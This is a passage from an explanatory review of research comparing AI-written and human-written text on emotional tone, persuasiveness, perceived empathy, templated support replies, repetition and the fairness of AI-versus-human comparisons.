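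*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* provides better evidence of the direction of the emotional shift. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave four models about 23,000 Twitter and Reddit posts on climate change, and used a classifier to label the emotion in each post and in the text the models generated. Google's Gemma gave neutral replies to more than half of the angry Reddit comments, and the same was true for comments expressing fear, disgust, sadness, joy or surprise. Across the four models, most of the generated text also expressed emotions such as anger and fear less intensely than the original posts did.

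The task made a difference. When Gemma was asked to continue an angry comment as if it were the author, its text was also angry in 34% of cases. It sometimes introduced anger too, as in 21% of its replies to comments that expressed disgust. The researchers compared each reply with the post it answered, not with what a person would have replied. A person answering a furious stranger may also be calmer than the stranger, so part of the drop in anger could come from the role of replying.

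When models talk to each other, their tone goes beyond neutral to cheerful. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the members of a chatroom and compared their messages with two collections of human chats. The models' messages were more positive, with fewer words of disagreement and fewer negations. They also had more words such as "because" and "think", which may help make AI text sound reasoned. Bai and colleagues also found few negations in GPT-3's essays on smoking, although the models and the kind of writing were quite different.

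When Bian and colleagues enlarged the group from five members to 32, using one small model, the conversation became steadily more positive. Each model was replying to others that were already being agreeable. Crowdworkers wrote the human chats for a dataset and had little reason to quarrel, so the real difference between AI and human conversations is probably larger. The models also varied in how positive they were. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, did not differ significantly in sentiment from one of the two human collections.

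### Calm wording can still be emotional

AI text doesn't always contain less emotion than human text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the AI revisions with the students' own.

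The students' own revisions typically changed the share of emotional words by less than 5%. The models' general revisions increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. These increases are too small to support the rough doubling described in the paper's introduction. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60% and raised the analytic score, so the text became more impersonal even as it used more emotional words.

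One of the published examples shows how both can happen. A student had mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". OpenAI's GPT-5 mini turned this into "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". A word counter would still find the death in the new version, but it leaves out the woman and the phrase "at the hands of", which made the car sound like a killer. The invented sentences about assault weapons changed in the same way, and this suggests that readers find a text calm when it describes harm without blaming anyone.

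Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an LLM as much as they liked. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without access. Heavy users' essays also used more statistics and expert opinion. Because people chose how much to use the LLM, those with weaker opinions may have been more likely to use it heavily. A habit of not taking sides would make AI text seem calm in everyday use, but it cannot explain the results on smoking and guns, where the models argued for one side as instructed.

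Anger hardly features in medical answers. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) coded the emotion in each sentence of answers by physicians, ChatGPT and Gemini to 100 questions from a telehealth website. Neutral, factual statements dominated all 100 of the physicians' answers and 99 of the 100 from each chatbot. The abstract gives anger as the main emotion in the two exceptions, but the results section gives fear, which makes more sense because both chatbots were urging the patient to seek immediate care.

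Anger was never among the three most common emotions in a physician's answer. It ranked second in one answer from each chatbot and third in three from Gemini. The researchers' definition of anger included indignation on the patient's behalf, such as protesting that a doctor had not taken someone seriously, so these few answers may not have been hostile. Other emotions differed more. Compassion ranked second in 80 of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 57 of the physicians' and 51 of Gemini's, while fear ranked second in 33 of Gemini's and 10 of the physicians'. Sounding angry was therefore not why physicians did worse in the empathy comparisons. The gap in anger between AI and human messages appears on subjects that people get angry about.

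### How a model can end up angrier than the person it imitates

Models can also write angrily. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models stand in for 1,186 X users who had argued about the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to the same posts the users had replied to. In one version, the model received only the user's political leaning, and in the other it received the user's profile and 30 of their tweets.

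The researchers scored every reply with Perspective API, a tool that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.6 as toxic. About 5% of the users' own replies counted as toxic. When the prompt gave only the political leaning, few of the models' replies did. When it included the 30 tweets, more of them did, and Google's models exceeded the human rate.

They might simply have been copying rude people accurately. To check, Nudo and colleagues ranked each generated reply against the 30 tweets in its prompt:

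percentile of a reply = share of the user's 30 tweets that are no more toxic than the reply.

Faithful imitations would fall above the 50th percentile for toxicity about as often as below it, but nearly all the models produced replies above it more often. Replies from Google's models were especially common at the 100th percentile, meaning they were at least as toxic as the worst of the 30 tweets. Some of this could be due to the posts, since a provocative thread may draw a ruder reply than the user's average tweet. But the models also exaggerated other habits. Only about 4% of the human tweets contained a hashtag and 13% an emoji, while roughly half of Mistral's replies contained them. The models seem to exaggerate anger, as they do other striking traits, once they have been shown it.

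In the ranking by Pagan and colleagues, toxicity became more useful for spotting AI replies on X and Reddit after the models had seen samples of a user's writing. The replies may still have been too mild, but they may equally have become too harsh.

These models therefore write calmly by default, but a different prompt can change that. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for a persuasive message of a certain length without specifying a tone, so their results describe the models' default style.

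### Persuasion and perceived truth

On average, AI messages have not been more convincing than human ones, even though they come across as calmer, more logical and better informed. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled difference was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Expressed in the same terms as the empathy results, the AI would be more persuasive about 51% of the time.

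Two of the 12 comparisons come from Bai and colleagues, so the meta-analysis is not a fully independent check on their result. It covers research only up to May 2025, and the newest model it includes is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Results varied between comparisons by more than chance would explain, with an I² of 76%. Hölbling and colleagues tested the model, subject and format separately as possible causes, and none made a significant difference.

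When the researchers put all three factors into one calculation, the AI did better in back-and-forth conversation than with single messages. But the calculation also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors are equal, which is hard to believe. The researchers estimated five differences from only 12 results, and they warn that the calculation may be fitting noise.

The average may be near zero because sounding logical helps the AI about as much as its lack of stories and originality hurts it, as the mediation analysis suggested. Alternatively, readers' impressions of the author may have little to do with whether they change their minds about gun laws. Either way, a difference in how readers rate the writers is a poor guide to how the messages will affect their opinions.

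Readers may judge the message itself differently. *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better* reports four experiments that compared messages by GPT-4o with messages by ordinary people. In the first two, readers found the AI's messages easier to read, liked them more and thought they were more likely to be true. By objective measures, however, the human messages were easier to read.

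The same mismatch could arise with the texts in other studies. Readability formulas such as Flesch–Kincaid use the length of words and sentences to estimate the school grade a reader needs. The AI messages in the experiments by Bai and colleagues scored about one grade harder than the human ones, and Burns and colleagues found Gemini's medical answers about two grades harder than the physicians', so short words don't explain why AI text feels easy.

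The third experiment with GPT-4o used AI and human messages of equal measured difficulty, and the AI's were still ahead on all three ratings. The fourth also matched the arguments, and the result was the same. This rules out the simplest explanation, that GPT-4o had picked better or more familiar points. When two messages make the same case and one still seems truer, the wording must be responsible. Wording could make a false claim seem truer just as easily as a true one, though Bai and colleagues, for ethical reasons, did not test messages containing misinformation.

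The paper's proposed explanation is predictability. Readers anticipate the next words, and an LLM writes by choosing words that are likely to come next. Its sentences may therefore match readers' expectations and feel easy to read, and readers may take that ease as a sign that the message is true. The experiments controlled for difficulty and for arguments but did not vary predictability. A direct test would compare messages that make the same points in more and less predictable words.

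## The view that AI messages contain more of what people recognise as empathy

The simplest explanation for AI's higher empathy ratings is the wording of its replies. If wording alone can make an argument seem truer, it can presumably make a reply seem kinder too. Readers in a blind comparison have only the words to judge by, so if AI replies more often acknowledge a fear, or show that the writer has taken in the whole message, readers will rate them as more empathic.

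Because this explanation is about text, researchers can test it by examining what the replies contain.

### How much the words matter

In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, changing the writer shifted empathy ratings by 1.02 points and changing the label shifted them by 0.30, so the text had about 3.4 times as much effect as the label. The chatbot's replies were rated as more empathic than the physicians' even when the chatbot's had the less favourable label and the physicians' had the more favourable one.

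Each participant read only one reply, so side-by-side comparison with longer, warmer replies can't explain why participants rated the physicians' replies lower.

They also rated the reply's quality, how far they trusted it, how good it was, and how much they would like a doctor to answer them that way. The pattern was the same for each rating, but the relative effects of the text and the label varied. For quality, the actual writer made a difference of 0.91 points and the label 0.19. For trust, the figures were 0.82 and 0.36. People seem to care more about who they think wrote a reply when deciding whether to trust it than when judging how informative it is.

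All five ratings moved together, which slightly weakens the explanation. Readers who like a reply overall may rate it highly on everything, including empathy. The gap in quality was almost as large as the gap in empathy, so we can't tell from these ratings whether readers were responding to the empathic phrases in particular.

### What the chatbot's replies contained

To find out what might have impressed readers, Ruben and colleagues had 11 undergraduates code the replies for 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). Five or six coders read each reply, without knowing who had written it or that the study involved AI. These are ten of the features:

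| Feature | Chatbot | Physicians | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraged follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgemental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
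| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |

The largest difference between the physicians' replies and the chatbot's was that the physicians seemed rushed. The chatbot also did much more to show that it had understood the question, to present the problem as a shared one and to encourage the patient to seek further care. The phrases people usually associate with AI empathy, such as "it's understandable that you're anxious", accounted for one of the smaller differences. The replies differed in content as well as warmth, since the chatbot gave more medical information.

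The researchers then grouped features that tended to occur together and used the groups to predict how empathic participants found each reply. Among the physicians' replies, the groups explained 62% of the variation in ratings. Physicians who validated, reassured, listened and did not seem rushed received higher ratings, as did those who structured their replies clearly and encouraged follow-up. This is consistent with the view that readers respond to recognisable elements of the text.

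Among the chatbot's replies, however, the coded features explained only 22% of the variation in empathy ratings, and four groups of random numbers would explain about 6% in a sample of 65. The chatbot's ratings were as spread out as the physicians', so a narrower spread does not account for the low figure. Much of the difference in how empathic the chatbot's replies seemed must come from something the coders did not record, or from chance differences between raters.

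One of the published exchanges suggests that a list of features can miss whether a reply addresses what the patient is afraid of. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta had read that people who don't have it treated in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure describes people who never get treatment, and added, "YOU are not a statistic." The chatbot did more to validate the patient, acknowledging their anxiety twice. It also described the condition and its treatment and suggested seeing a mental health professional, but it never mentioned the figure of 35.

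### The template

A reply can also follow a pattern from one sentence to the next. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024), Lee, Suh and colleagues observed that models write empathic replies in predictable styles, recognisable from their punctuation, emojis and word choice. Gueorguieva and colleagues later studied what each phrase does for the recipient. They defined ten "tactics" and labelled them in 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 replies from people.

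Seven of the tactics appear in this invented reply to someone who has missed out on a promotion:

| Text | Tactic |
|---|---|
| I'm so sorry. | Emotional expression (X) |
| You put in two years of extra work, and they chose someone newer. | Paraphrasing (P) |
| Anyone would feel hurt by that. | Validation (V) |
| You've shown real determination. | Empowerment (E) |
| You could ask your manager what decided it. | Advice (A) |
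| Many companies give written feedback on request. | Information (I) |
| One decision doesn't define your career. | Reappraisal (R) |

The other three tactics are asking questions, offering to help in person ("assistance") and sharing a similar experience of one's own ("self-disclosure").

Once every phrase has a letter, a reply becomes a string such as XPVEAIR, and researchers can search for patterns in it with a regular expression, a formula that describes a family of strings. The opening of the template is

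X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

where "?" means that an item is optional and "+" means one or more items from the brackets in any order. In words, the reply may start with an expression of feeling. It then paraphrases or validates, possibly adds some encouragement or another expression of feeling, and goes on to advise, inform or paraphrase. In the invented reply, this opening covers six of the seven tactics. The full template adds further rounds, alternating between comforting tactics (V, X, E or R) and practical ones (A, I or P), so it covers the reappraisal as well.

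The researchers developed the template on replies to 101 Reddit posts, then tried it on a new set of 1,000 posts with newer models:

| Writer | Replies that fit the opening | Replies that fit the full template | Share of those replies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
| Freelancers | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
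| **Second study** | | | |
| Reddit users | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

A template chosen to fit one set of texts usually fits new texts less well, so the high rates in the second study are good evidence that this one is real. Remarkably, models from three companies share it.

However, the opening is looser than "comfort first, then advise" suggests. Paraphrasing counts in both halves, so a reply that paraphrases, validates and paraphrases again fits without giving any advice. Of Llama 3.3's replies, 88% fitted the opening, but only 55% contained advice and 20% contained information, so at least 13% fitted it with neither. The more dependable finding is that models begin by restating the problem and saying that the person's feelings make sense.

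The freelancers, who had a background in psychology, used the opening five times as often as the Reddit users. The template resembles what courses on counselling or active listening teach, and some freelancers may have learned it there. Some may also have used AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues discarded the few replies that showed obvious signs of AI use but could not rule out others, and any AI-written replies that remained would make the human replies look more templated than they were.

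The comparison also exaggerates how much more varied people are. The freelancers' 290 replies came from 27 writers, whereas each model is in effect a single writer answering the same instructions each time. One freelancer's replies might also look rather alike. The number of writers doesn't explain why different models resemble one another, but the models all received the same prompt, which told them to act as a peer supporter and write an "appropriate and empathic response".

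### What the models leave out

The models and the freelancers used about the same number of different tactics per reply, a little over five, but the models used the same ones in nearly every reply. In the first study, each model paraphrased in at least 97% of its replies and gave advice in at least 89%. The models asked questions in 1% to 11% of replies, depending on the model, and offered help about as rarely. No model shared an experience of its own, compared with 17% of the freelancers and 68% of the Reddit users.

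A model has no divorce or bereavement to describe, and inventing one would be deceptive. The lack of questions is harder to defend, because asking shows interest and helps reveal what the person needs. But raters comparing single messages rarely give credit for it, as a reader who sees only one reply may find a question less satisfying than an answer. Ruben and colleagues excluded exchanges in which the reply asked for more information, reasoning that the conversation would have continued. This removed only 12 of the original 195 exchanges, but those were the ones in which asking might have counted in the human's favour.

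### Whether the right words cause the high ratings

The models used the template more than the freelancers did, and readers rated the models' replies as more empathic. This doesn't show that the template caused the higher ratings, because the models' replies could also have been clearer, more polished or better suited to the post. Comparing the 40% of freelancers' replies that fit the template with the 60% that don't would help test this. If the template raises ratings, readers should have rated the first group higher.

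A stronger test is to change what people write. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort an LLM playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. Each had three four-minute text conversations. Between conversations, some received feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos, some had both, and a control group had neither. Another LLM scored each conversation, adding points for validating emotions, showing understanding and encouraging the other person to say more, and subtracting points for giving unsolicited advice, dismissing emotions and talking about oneself.

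The videos raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations relative to no training, the AI coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26. Participants wrote about 200 words per conversation both before and after training, so the improvement came from what they wrote rather than its length.

The researchers also found that people's feelings had little to do with how empathic their messages were. Participants' ratings of their own general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their messages' scores. After the conversations, 87% believed they had clearly shown understanding, but the LLM judged that only 9% had done so effectively. If many people feel sympathy but don't put it into words, an AI that doesn't care but always expresses sympathy will be rated as more empathic than them in a blind comparison.

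To check the LLM's scores against human opinion, Kumar and colleagues asked another 150 people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. When the scores differed by one point, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the difference was five points and 93% when it was ten. The AI coach raised scores by about 2.9 points. The researchers estimate that readers would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the choices implies about 58%. Coaching therefore helped noticeably, but less than the change in scores suggests.

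This is good evidence that people can learn to write in a way that readers find more empathic, but weaker evidence for the AI template. The coach encouraged questions and discouraged advice, which is nearly the opposite of what models do when answering a single post. Across all groups, only 12.5% of participants' conversations followed the template's usual order, and this share did not rise after AI coaching. People came across as more empathic without following the template more often, so it can't be the only way to do so.

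### Where the words come from

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton offers an explanation of how models came to write this way. He compares it to the "wisdom of the crowd", in which the average of many people's guesses tends to be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. The classic example comes from 1906, when the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses of an animal's weight at a livestock fair and found that their average was very close to the true weight.

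Averaging works because individual errors cancel out. Suppose that everyone's guess is off by the same shared error b, plus a personal error with a standard deviation of σ. If the personal errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of n guesses is

b² + σ² / n.

With hundreds of guesses, the second term almost disappears, but the first, which is the mistake everybody makes, does not shrink.

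Thornton suggests that something similar happens when an LLM learns from countless people's attempts to console one another, which would make AI empathy a synthesis of human empathy. One person's reply is tactless and another's digresses, but these faults differ from person to person. Combining the replies "wears off the sharp edges", as Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science, and leaves what most people would recognise as good support.

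If the account is right, models should use the same tactics as people, but with less variation. The first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues fits this well. Each tactic's frequency among the freelancers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with its frequency in a model's replies. Tactics that were common among the freelancers appeared in nearly all of the models' replies, and rare ones appeared in almost none.

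A majority vote would produce that kind of exaggeration. If nine writers voted on whether a reply should include a personal story, and each had a 17% chance of voting yes, as the freelancers' habits suggest, a majority would vote for it only about 1% of the time.

The Reddit users fit less well. If each voter has a 68% chance of favouring a personal story, the story wins about 88% of the time, yet the models in the first study never told one. This may be because developers want to avoid false claims about a model's life. But only 12% of the Reddit users' replies fitted the template's opening, even though the replies were the most popular comments on forums where people go for support. Averaging such replies would not obviously produce the template. The models seem to have drawn on a more select group, closer to counsellors than to ordinary forum users.

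The analogy is also incomplete, because an LLM predicts one word after another rather than averaging finished replies. A model that imitated human writing perfectly would be tactless about as often as people are. Either the prompt or the training that turns the model into an assistant has to steer it towards the better replies. Thornton's account explains where a model gets its supportive phrases better than it explains why the model uses them so consistently.

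Kumar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that good replies are similar to one another. They measured how much each message differed from the most similar message by another participant in the same situation, with 0 meaning identical. The average was about 0.44 for a random selection of conversations but between 0.35 and 0.38 for the highest-scoring tenth. If the best comforters say similar things, a system that favours typical phrasing could sound like one of them. However, the LLM had chosen the best conversations by scoring the same six behaviours in each, which would make them somewhat alike in any case. Messages from four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, differed even less, at 0.18 to 0.20.

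A system needs more than access to many people's kind words to outdo human replies. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* describes an earlier system that answered people by reusing messages from a peer-support platform. Users liked most of its responses but clearly preferred those that peers had written for them. Thornton would point out that a reused message keeps its author's quirks. It also can't restate the new person's problem, which LLMs do almost every time. The comparison doesn't show which of these two shortcomings explains the users' preference.

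### Whether AI does better because it never tires

The psychologist Desmond Ong, who worked on both the review of 23 studies and the template research, gives a more practical reason for AI's appeal. An AI will answer at two in the morning and, as Ong told the Association for Psychological Science, "it's never tired, it's always patient". People get distracted, lose patience and burn out. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues also stress that AI can simulate empathy without the biases that affect people (*In praise of empathic AI*).

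This fits the largest difference the coders found between chatbot and physician replies, which was that the physicians seemed rushed. It also explains why an AI's hundredth reply is as thorough as its first. But it doesn't predict the template, because a writer with unlimited patience could just as well ask careful questions or explore one worry in depth.

Tiredness also doesn't easily explain why the freelancers received lower ratings. They charged between $18 and $30 an hour, had instructions to give their best empathic response, and wrote 10 to 17 replies in about an hour and a half to two hours. They wrote at least as much as the models did. They may have tired towards the end, and the researchers could check this by comparing each writer's first and last replies. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, only 1.6% of the untrained participants got reliably worse over three conversations,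 while 2.9% improved. Twelve minutes is too short to test the effects of a long shift, but people were already missing chances to show understanding when they were fresh.

Patience and availability probably matter more to someone deciding whom to confide in than to someone rating a single message, because a rater can't tell from one reply whether its writer would still be available late at night.

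### Whether the formula wears thin

A comforting phrase may become irritating with repetition. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe the AI replies as "clichéd" and expect people to notice the pattern after several interactions. Ruben and colleagues suggest that readers may have liked the chatbot's phrases partly because they rarely hear them from doctors. If so, the chatbot's advantage would shrink as such phrases became common.

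Models do repeat tactics within a conversation. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 322 emotional-support conversations between people and older LLMs. When a model used a tactic in one message, it used the same tactic in its next message 50% to 56% of the time. Human supporters in a separate set of 50 conversations did so 27% of the time.

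Length could explain part of this gap. In a later test by the same researchers, the human messages averaged 21 words and about two tactics, while two small models wrote 70 to 75 words and used about four and a half. A writer who picked an average of four and a half of the ten tactics at random for each message would repeat any given one 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a writer who picked two. Length is unlikely to explain all of the gap, because the researchers found that using a tactic once made a model much more likely to use it again, but had only a limited effect on people.

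They then checked whether repetition put users off, using 69 conversations that users had rated afterwards. Users whose conversations were more repetitive were less willing to use the AI again (r = −0.29, P = 0.017). Repetition was not significantly related to how engaged they felt, how positive they found the interaction or whether they felt they had succeeded. Zhan and colleagues call this direct evidence that repetition has consequences, which is too strong. They tested eight correlations, and this one would not be significant after a standard correction for that number. A difficult conversation might also make a model repeat itself and leave the user dissatisfied.

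The researchers also trained two versions of each of the two small models. One was rewarded only for empathic quality, and the other was also rewarded when its mix of tactics differed from that of its previous message. On a five-point scale, the quality reward raised the models' empathy scores from 3.60 to 4.42 and from 3.75 to 4.62. Adding the reward for variety brought them to 4.54 and 4.67. Nearly all the improvement came from training for quality, even though that training alone made the models more repetitive. The scores came from another LLM, which may penalise repetition less than a person in distress would.

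Studies lasting several weeks come closer to ordinary use, but their results conflict. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those assigned to an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. Their sense of being understood rose slightly over time, whether the AI affirmed their views or stayed neutral, although neither AI remembered earlier conversations.

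*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), however, found that people felt less connected and understood as they kept talking to an AI. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to versions of Llama 3.1 that the researchers had made warmer or colder by adjusting the model's internal activity. Ratings of connection and understanding fell by about 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, and fell faster with the warmer versions. People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points.

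The two studies asked about understanding in different ways, and half of the British participants discussed politics instead of personal matters. Both changes were small, so people's sense of being understood seems fairly stable over a month. The decline in warmth's appeal was larger, and it is a more serious problem for AI's advantage because most researchers collect ratings after a single message. But Kirk and colleagues compared warm AI with cold AI, and human replies might also become somewhat less appealing after 20 conversations.

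Long studies can also miss boredom, because bored participants may drop out. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), users of an exercise-coaching chatbot rated it as slightly more empathic each week, a trend just short of statistical significance. The researchers acknowledge that their chatbot was repetitive and that earlier work links repetition to dropout, so the users still giving ratings may have been those who minded it least. This is less of a concern in the British trial, which 89% of participants completed.

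None of these experiments varied only the template. Gueorguieva and colleagues' ratings could provide a first indication. Each of their 500 raters read four to eight replies in random order, so the researchers could check whether the models' lead was already shrinking by the last reply.

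## The view that the comparisons favour the machine

Better wording explains the ratings only if the comparisons were fair. Sceptics doubt that they were for several reasons, which lead to different predictions. If effort is the problem, AI's lead should shrink when people try harder, and if length is the problem, the lead should disappear when people and models write the same amount.

### Effort and training

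*Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) is an example of a lopsided comparison. The researcher recruited British healthcare workers online and asked what they would say in nine situations, such as telling a patient that the lab had lost a blood sample. They finished in 8 to 15 minutes, or between 50 and 100 seconds per reply. The researcher gave ChatGPT and Claude more help, rewording the first prompts when they produced disclaimers or lists of steps, asking for the chatbot's "best response" and keeping only the words it proposed saying. Thirty raters gave ChatGPT and Claude an average of 4.1 out of 5 for compassion and the healthcare workers 2.6. The lowest-scoring reply, which ended "Sorry about that," told the patient that the sample had clotted.

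The freelancers recruited by Gueorguieva and colleagues spent roughly 5 to 12 minutes on each reply and averaged more than a point higher than the healthcare workers. AI scored about the same in both studies. The situations differed, so the human averages aren't strictly comparable.

Extra effort doesn't always help, however. *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing* reports four experiments with 3,740 participants. People and GPT-4 suggested less distressing ways of looking at an upsetting situation. GPT-4 did better than trained people in the first experiment. In the second, the researchers paid people for better suggestions, and they spent longer on the task but did not narrow the gap. Reframing is only one way of comforting someone, and money may motivate people less than concern for a friend would. Still, the result counts against the idea that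 human writers weren't trying. So does GPT-4's lead over trained crisis responders. Human arguments for a smoking ban also sounded angrier than GPT-3's, even with a $100 prize on offer.

Two findings weaken another possible objection, that researchers coach the AI by telling it to be empathic. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4's replies averaged 4.09 for empathy after a plain request for an empathic response and 4.14 after a more demanding one, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the health-care studies, according to Howcroft and colleagues, researchers generally did not ask the chatbot to emphasise empathy.

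### Length

In the study by Ayers and colleagues, the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' replies averaged 52. A reply four times as long has room to acknowledge a fear, explain the likely cause and wish the patient well.

In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, longer replies also scored higher, and length accounted for about 48% of the variation in the replies' average scores. This is weaker support for the sceptics than it seems, because the AI wrote most of the long replies. Raters may have liked the length or something else about the way ChatGPT and Claude write, and the calculation can't separate the two.

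Comparing individual situations helps a little to separate the effect of length from that of wording. The AI replies were on average 113 characters longer than the human one when someone was struggling to understand an idea, and 433 characters longer when a patient was frustrated by a long wait in the emergency department. The AI's lead was 1.2 points in both cases. In the first, the healthcare worker wrote, "I think that you are struggling with this concept," while Claude wrote, "I know this can be a tricky idea to grasp." The healthcare worker attributed the problem to the person, while Claude attributed it to the idea, and this difference is unrelated to length.

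The paper's length figures need some caution. It gives an average difference of 37 characters for a situation about a cancelled trip, but Claude's published reply has 83 words and the human one 39.

Changing the length of the replies deliberately is more informative. Howcroft and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT wrote both full and brief answers to questions about breast reconstruction. Medical students rated the full answers significantly more empathic than those of surgeons and other clinicians. The brief answers also scored higher than the clinicians', but not significantly so (P = 0.125). Shortening the answers evidently reduced the chatbot's lead, but the study was too small to show whether people rate brief AI answers as somewhat more empathic than clinicians' answers or only equally so.

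The comparison with freelancers provides the best evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. The freelancers and GPT-4 Turbo both averaged 234 words per reply, yet readers rated GPT-4 Turbo's replies as more empathic (d = 0.39). Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 averaged only 147 and 166 words, and readers also rated their replies as more empathic than the freelancers' (d = 0.37 and 0.45). The freelancers' replies varied widely in length, with a standard deviation of 141 words, so many individual comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo were uneven even though the averages matched. The people with cancer who preferred AI-written statements, however, compared pairs in which both statements were the same length.

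Whether researchers should equalise the length of replies depends on what they want to know. Someone choosing between a chatbot and a busy forum would get a longer reply from the chatbot, so length is part of what the chatbot offers. To find out whether AI is better at putting comfort into words, researchers need to hold length constant.

### Onlookers and crude scales

The raters in the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed were all onlookers, who might be impressed by phrases that a frightened patient would find hollow. In five studies, all the raters were health professionals. In the one study on mental health, the raters were a psychology undergraduate and a trainee psychologist.

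The available evidence doesn't suggest that AI leads only when onlookers do the rating. Patients and surgeons both preferred GPT-4's answers to questions about thyroid disease, and the result was statistically stronger among the patients. In the fourth reframing experiment, participants described an upsetting situation from their own lives, received a response in real time from GPT-4 or another person, and rated it. According to the project's website, *Rethinking negative emotional scenarios*, GPT-4's suggestions were rated more effective, novel and empathic in all four experiments. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* reports that AI messages also did more to improve people's feelings in situations involving anger and fear, though not sadness.

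The objection to the scales is stronger. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, and eight of them used a single question answered from 1 to 5. The wording also varied. One study asked how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, others asked about compassion or consideration for the patient's perspective, and another combined respect, compassion and emotional connection in one score. A cheerful reply can be friendly without showing understanding, and the study that asked about friendliness found one of the larger leads for AI, at 1.44 standard deviations.

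The only study that used a validated instrument, the CARE scale, found a very small lead, but the scale was a poor fit for the task. Its designers meant it for consultations, and one item is whether the doctor let patients tell their story. A single written answer gives raters almost no basis for scoring that item, whoever wrote it, so the scale could hide a real difference.

Howcroft and colleagues also assessed each study with ROBINS-I, a tool for judging how far flaws in a non-randomised study could distort its results. Six studies had a serious risk of bias. Four of them took their material from Reddit, where people may post because they can't get timely care and doctors may write differently than they would to their own patients. In the other two, a human expert checked the AI's replies and could block unsafe ones, so the ratings reflect the AI and the expert together.

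If these flaws had produced AI's lead, it should disappear in the other studies, but it remains substantial. The pooled analysis includes four of the six studies with a serious risk of bias, and the simple average of their effects is 1.28. For the nine with a moderate risk, it is 0.72. Effects in the moderate-risk group range from −0.99 to 2.08, so the difference between the two averages could easily be due to chance.

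Training data may also have given the chatbots an unfair advantage. Six of the studies used questions or answers from public forums, which the models could have read during training. Howcroft and colleagues think this made little difference and point out that copying the doctors' less empathic answers would have lowered the AI's scores.

### A single written reply

*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* notes that many claims about AI's superior empathy rest on replies to short emotional passages. Written replies leave out much of what people do to comfort one another, such as a doctor's silence while a patient cries. All the comparisons in the health-care review used text. In one study, patients heard the AI's answers as audio, but the raters read transcripts. Telephone calls make up about 26% of appointments with general practitioners, and none of the 15 studies tested AI's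 advantage in calls.

Comparisons of single replies to strangers also leave out what a clinician knows about a patient. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, collected 163 messages that men had sent to a hospital after prostate cancer surgery, and the replies. Using an LLM to classify the messages, they estimated that 149 could be answered only with information from the patient's records, such as test results. A stranger has to be able to answer a forum question, so comparisons based on forums concentrate on the questions where a chatbot's lack of information about the patient matters least.

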